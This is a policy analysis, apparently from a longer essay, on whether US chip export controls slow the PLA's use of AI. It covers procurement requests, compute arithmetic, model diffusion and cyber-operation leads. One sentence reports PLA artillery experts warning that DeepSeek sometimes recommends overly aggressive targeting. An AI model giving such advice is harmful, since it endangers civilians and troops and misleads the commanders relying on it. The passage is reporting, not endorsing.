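Running a language model takes more hardware, though not much by commercial standards. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 wanted to use two models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, according to McFaul and Bresnick. At one byte per weight, one H100 can hold either model in memory. Retraining all 70 billion weights of the larger model takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes, which would fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on sixteen H100s. The laboratory may therefore have planned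 to adapt the models as well as run them.

Chinese chips could also run such models. A server with eight of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips has 1,024 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the full DeepSeek R1, so the controls can only delay such servers or make them more expensive.

Simulations of nuclear explosions, or of the air flowing around a missile, usually use 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. H100e is a poor measure of a chip's speed at this work. An H100 performs up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, while the newer B300 performs only a little over 1 trillion, because Nvidia designed it for the shorter numbers used in AI. BIS's threshold for a supercomputer is 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, which would take about 1,500 H100s. The H200 is as fast as the H100 at 64 bits, so by licensing it the United States also relaxed the controls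 on simulation, at least for civilian buyers.

China has its own processors for simulation too. Its Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2016, ran on Chinese-designed processors. A PLA unit sought 10 million core-hours in July 2024, which is modest by comparison, since a machine with 100,000 cores would supply them in about four days.

Designing a working nuclear warhead takes little computing. In June 1993, nine months after the last American nuclear test, the world's fastest computer was at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and ran at about 60 billion operations per second. A single H100 chip is about a thousand times as fast. It takes far more computing to predict, without a test, how a new or ageing warhead will behave. China has only about 45 past tests to check its simulations against, compared with more than 1,000 for the United States. The controls could slow this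 work if Chinese processors aren't good enough, but the published purchase requests leave out classified projects, so they can't be used to tell whether this has happened.

Only training leading models takes so many AI chips that a buyer will struggle to get them unnoticed. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. The controls therefore put the most pressure on companies, and only indirectly on the PLA.

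### What the PLA has asked for

Probasco and colleagues collected about 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 but did not break them down by type, because many are vague or cover several tasks at once. The requests suggest that the Chinese military is trying out many modest tools.

Many of the requests are for decision-support software, which gathers information and suggests what a commander might do. Some of the requested systems would scan news, social media and business data to predict unrest or political tension. One would let operators control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants such systems partly to make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its officers.

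In targeting, most requests concern finding, identifying and tracking objects, often by combining satellite images, radar and video. A few concern assessing damage after a strike. These tasks can require little computing power. If a model needs 100 billion operations to search one square kilometre of satellite imagery at a resolution of one metre, an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could search 20 million square kilometres, about twice the area of China, in under an hour and a half. Collecting and transmitting that many new images would probably take longer than searching them.

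The PLA also wants help finding American submarines. It has asked for software that recognises vessels by their sound, improves torpedo homing and predicts the water temperatures that bend sonar signals. Some of this work involves so much ocean data that the PLA made separate requests for storage and computing power. Other requests are for tracking satellites and predicting their orbits, though Probasco and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the "algorithm" in such a request was AI or ordinary orbital mechanics.

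Besides small budgets, many of the requests have deadlines of only three to six months. A supplier with so little time and money will usually adapt an existing model and run it on ordinary servers. The large and secret projects missing from the sample may need much more computing power.

Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the PLA has asked for language models by name. In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence. In August 2025, another unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. McFaul and Bresnick also describe requests for DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

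Counts of such requests vary by source. Cheung and Lau found dozens in six months of 2025, on a platform that publishes about 25,000 notices of all kinds every day. A Reuters investigation published in BusinessWorld that October found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen.

Congressional investigators traced the PLA's interest in commercial models to October 2024, when a PLA notice asked for models from Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, for a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The investigators also cite a July notice for a cyber range. It uses the same phrases as the Anhui notice, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so the two may concern the same project.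 The investigators did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

Much of the PLA's demand for AI is less directly related to combat. The PLA has also looked into using AI to write medical records and using models from Moonshot and MiniMax to develop software on isolated networks, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

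### From civilian laboratories to the military

McFaul and Bresnick argue that the controls can weaken the PLA even if it gets all the chips it wants. Chinese companies train models on American chips and publish the weights. The PLA can then download a model, adapt it and run it on its own network. If the companies have fewer chips, their models will improve more slowly, and the PLA will have weaker ones to adapt.

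The link between American chips and the PLA's models is well established. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The model that the PLA most often requests therefore benefited from the loophole that let Nvidia sell the H800 to China. Those chips were less than 2 per cent of the H800s that China bought legally, although DeepSeek's earlier experiments would have needed more. The Department of Defense estimates that DeepSeek and its parent company stockpiled about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation.

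The PLA also has many civilian suppliers that can adapt such models. Among the 338 that CSET studied, companies with no declared state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions.

Slowing the companies may not slow the PLA by the same amount. The United States can't recall published models, so the PLA can keep using every Chinese model released so far, along with versions that others have adapted. By March 2026 there were more than 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to Luong.

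A delay in getting the best models may also have little effect on a longer military project. If the PLA needs three years to build and test a command system, for example, it can start with today's model and switch to a better one near the end. A six-month delay in the better model would then matter little, as long as it arrived before the system was ready. In a three-month experiment, the PLA would have to use whichever model was available at the time.

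The PLA could also fall back on models that some American companies publish, and chip controls can't prevent this. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the May 2025 request is probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further on R1's answers. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in the joint report that IANS covered, concluded that the United States lacked open models that could compete with China's on price and performance. If that is right, a slowdown at Chinese laboratories would still leave the PLA with somewhat worse models.

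### When an older model is good enough

Even if Chinese models fall nine months behind, the upper limit Ahmed gives, the delay would hardly affect many military tasks. A year-old model may be good enough to translate documents, summarise reports or search files. A nine-month delay is unlikely to decide a battle, though the PLA would gain something from a better model.

Cyber operations are different because attackers and defenders compete directly. Finding a software flaw is most valuable before the other side finds and repairs it. If American defenders get a better model nine months before China does, they can fix many flaws before a Chinese model finds them. But the lead is useful only if they make the repairs, which often takes organisations months.

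In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The House committee says this put the model on a par with Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee concludes that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. However, the lag in its example is five months, only slightly less than six. The example is better evidence that a lead of that length gives little protection than that the lead has disappeared.

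Zhipu built the model despite already being on the Entity List. The committees also found that people linked to a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited Zhipu's headquarters. They had "moderate confidence" that these visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not report what the visitors discussed. The PLA can download the model, as anyone can, but it might want help adapting it.

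Efficient models also reduce the military's need for chips. Cheung and Lau describe PLA researchers who credit DeepSeek with making advanced reasoning possible on Huawei's weaker processors. If the chip shortage pushed Chinese laboratories to build efficient models, as Luong thinks, the controls may have made their models easier for the PLA to use.

Some of the Chinese claims about DeepSeek are unreliable, though. According to one paper, it is about an eighth the size of OpenAI's GPT-4 and therefore small enough for drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. The full R1 model needs 671 gigabytes of memory, so a drone could carry only a much smaller version. Experts at a PLA artillery academy agree that R1 is too large for small platforms. They recommend V3 as more compact, but the full V3 has just as many weights. They also warn that DeepSeek sometimes recommends overly aggressive targeting.

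### Obstacles other than chips

Before the controls, Chinese defence experts worried much more about other problems. Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, examined 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022. Fifty-nine of them discussed obstacles, and a majority of those came from the PLA, its academies or the defence industry. They raise these concerns, among others:

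- **Data.** China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training. Exercises are less intense than real combat, and some military records exist only on paper.
- **Sensors and networks.** Chinese underwater sensors are too weak, and drones produce more video than military links can carry. An enemy can also jam those links.
- **Testing.** Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and the PLA lacks common standards for doing so.
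- **Trust.** Commanders can't see why a model recommends an action. Several authors fear that mistakes could kill civilians or Chinese troops, or start a war.

The articles barely mention computing power. Some authors cite it as a limit on combining data from many sensors, and a few call for better Chinese chips, but more chips would not solve most of the problems the articles describe. Almost all the articles predate the October 2022 controls, so they can't show whether chips became a serious obstacle later.

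More computing power could help with the shortage of data. Several authors suggest using simulations to produce artificial examples, and a shortage of chips would limit how many the PLA could make. Even with enough chips, though, simulated battles may differ from real ones.

The Pentagon's December 2025 assessment gives some support to both sides. The department found that limited access to high-performance AI chips was still holding back China's AI industry in 2024. It also judged language models useful for writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda. But the assessment includes no estimate of how much the chip shortage held back any military system.

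Some of the PLA's reported weaknesses have little to do with chips. The Pentagon thinks that in a campaign of missile and air strikes on Taiwan, the PLA would probably struggle to assess damage quickly enough to recommend further strikes, because its forces find it hard to coordinate. Software can speed up image analysis, but officers still have to share the results and agree on what to hit next. The PLA was also still working out its basic doctrine for fighting with AI.

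In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick also questions whether the PLA has enough skilled staff and whether its centralised command would let officers make good use of AI advice. But he thinks the controls have held back China's AI ambitions "to some degree".

### The argument over military effect

Supporters of the controls can make a good case based on how armies will use AI once it becomes more capable, whether or not the PLA is short of chips today. A military might then run huge numbers of AI agents to search enemy networks for weaknesses, or simulate millions of battles to train drone swarms. A country with several times as much computing power could do more of this and would also have better models. Chip production takes years to build up, so controls imposed only once the military need was obvious would come too late.

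The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in its November 2026 annual report that the PLA was seeking Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons because Chinese processors still lagged, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). This finding supports the view that the PLA prefers Nvidia's chips, but not the commission's view that it already needs them.

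Critics can reply that even widespread military use would need only a small share of China's chips. On the simple assumptions used earlier, one H20 can run a model with 70 billion weights for about 37 users at once. If 100,000 officers or AI agents used it at the same time, the PLA would need about 2,700 H20s. If larger models and longer tasks raised that number tenfold, the total of 27,000 would still be less than 2 per cent of the H20s that China bought legally. The government could give the military that many without much harm to China's AI companies.

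This objection is strong for the uses that appear in published requests, but it would be weaker if each officer directed hundreds of agents. Giving 100,000 officers a hundred agents each, using the same 70-billion-weight model, would take about 270,000 H20s, and a larger model could take several times as many. The government would then have to choose between supplying chips to its army and to its AI companies, and taking them from the companies would slow development of the models the army uses.

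Even researchers who favour the controls expect only limited results. McFaul said in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that the wide range of technologies the PLA is pursuing "speaks to our limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization". He and Bresnick later argued that restricting the PLA's access to American computing power is still worthwhile, even if the PLA continues to modernise, because more computing power would help it.

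The disagreement depends mostly on how soon military AI will need large amounts of computing power and how much a lead of a few months is worth. The controls could most plausibly have an effect soon in cyber operations, where a short lead can matter and AI agents can use many chips. The critics are almost certainly right that the controls make little difference to target recognition on board drones.

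Neither the CSET studies nor the Pentagon's assessment of China's AI industry measures a change in China's military capability. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell how far the PLA is successfully adopting the technologies it requests, and they have no information on how well the resulting systems perform. Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing, for example, how reliably a PLA system detects submarines and how much better it would be with more computing power. China keeps its systems' reliability secret, and outsiders can only estimate the improvement from extra computing power.
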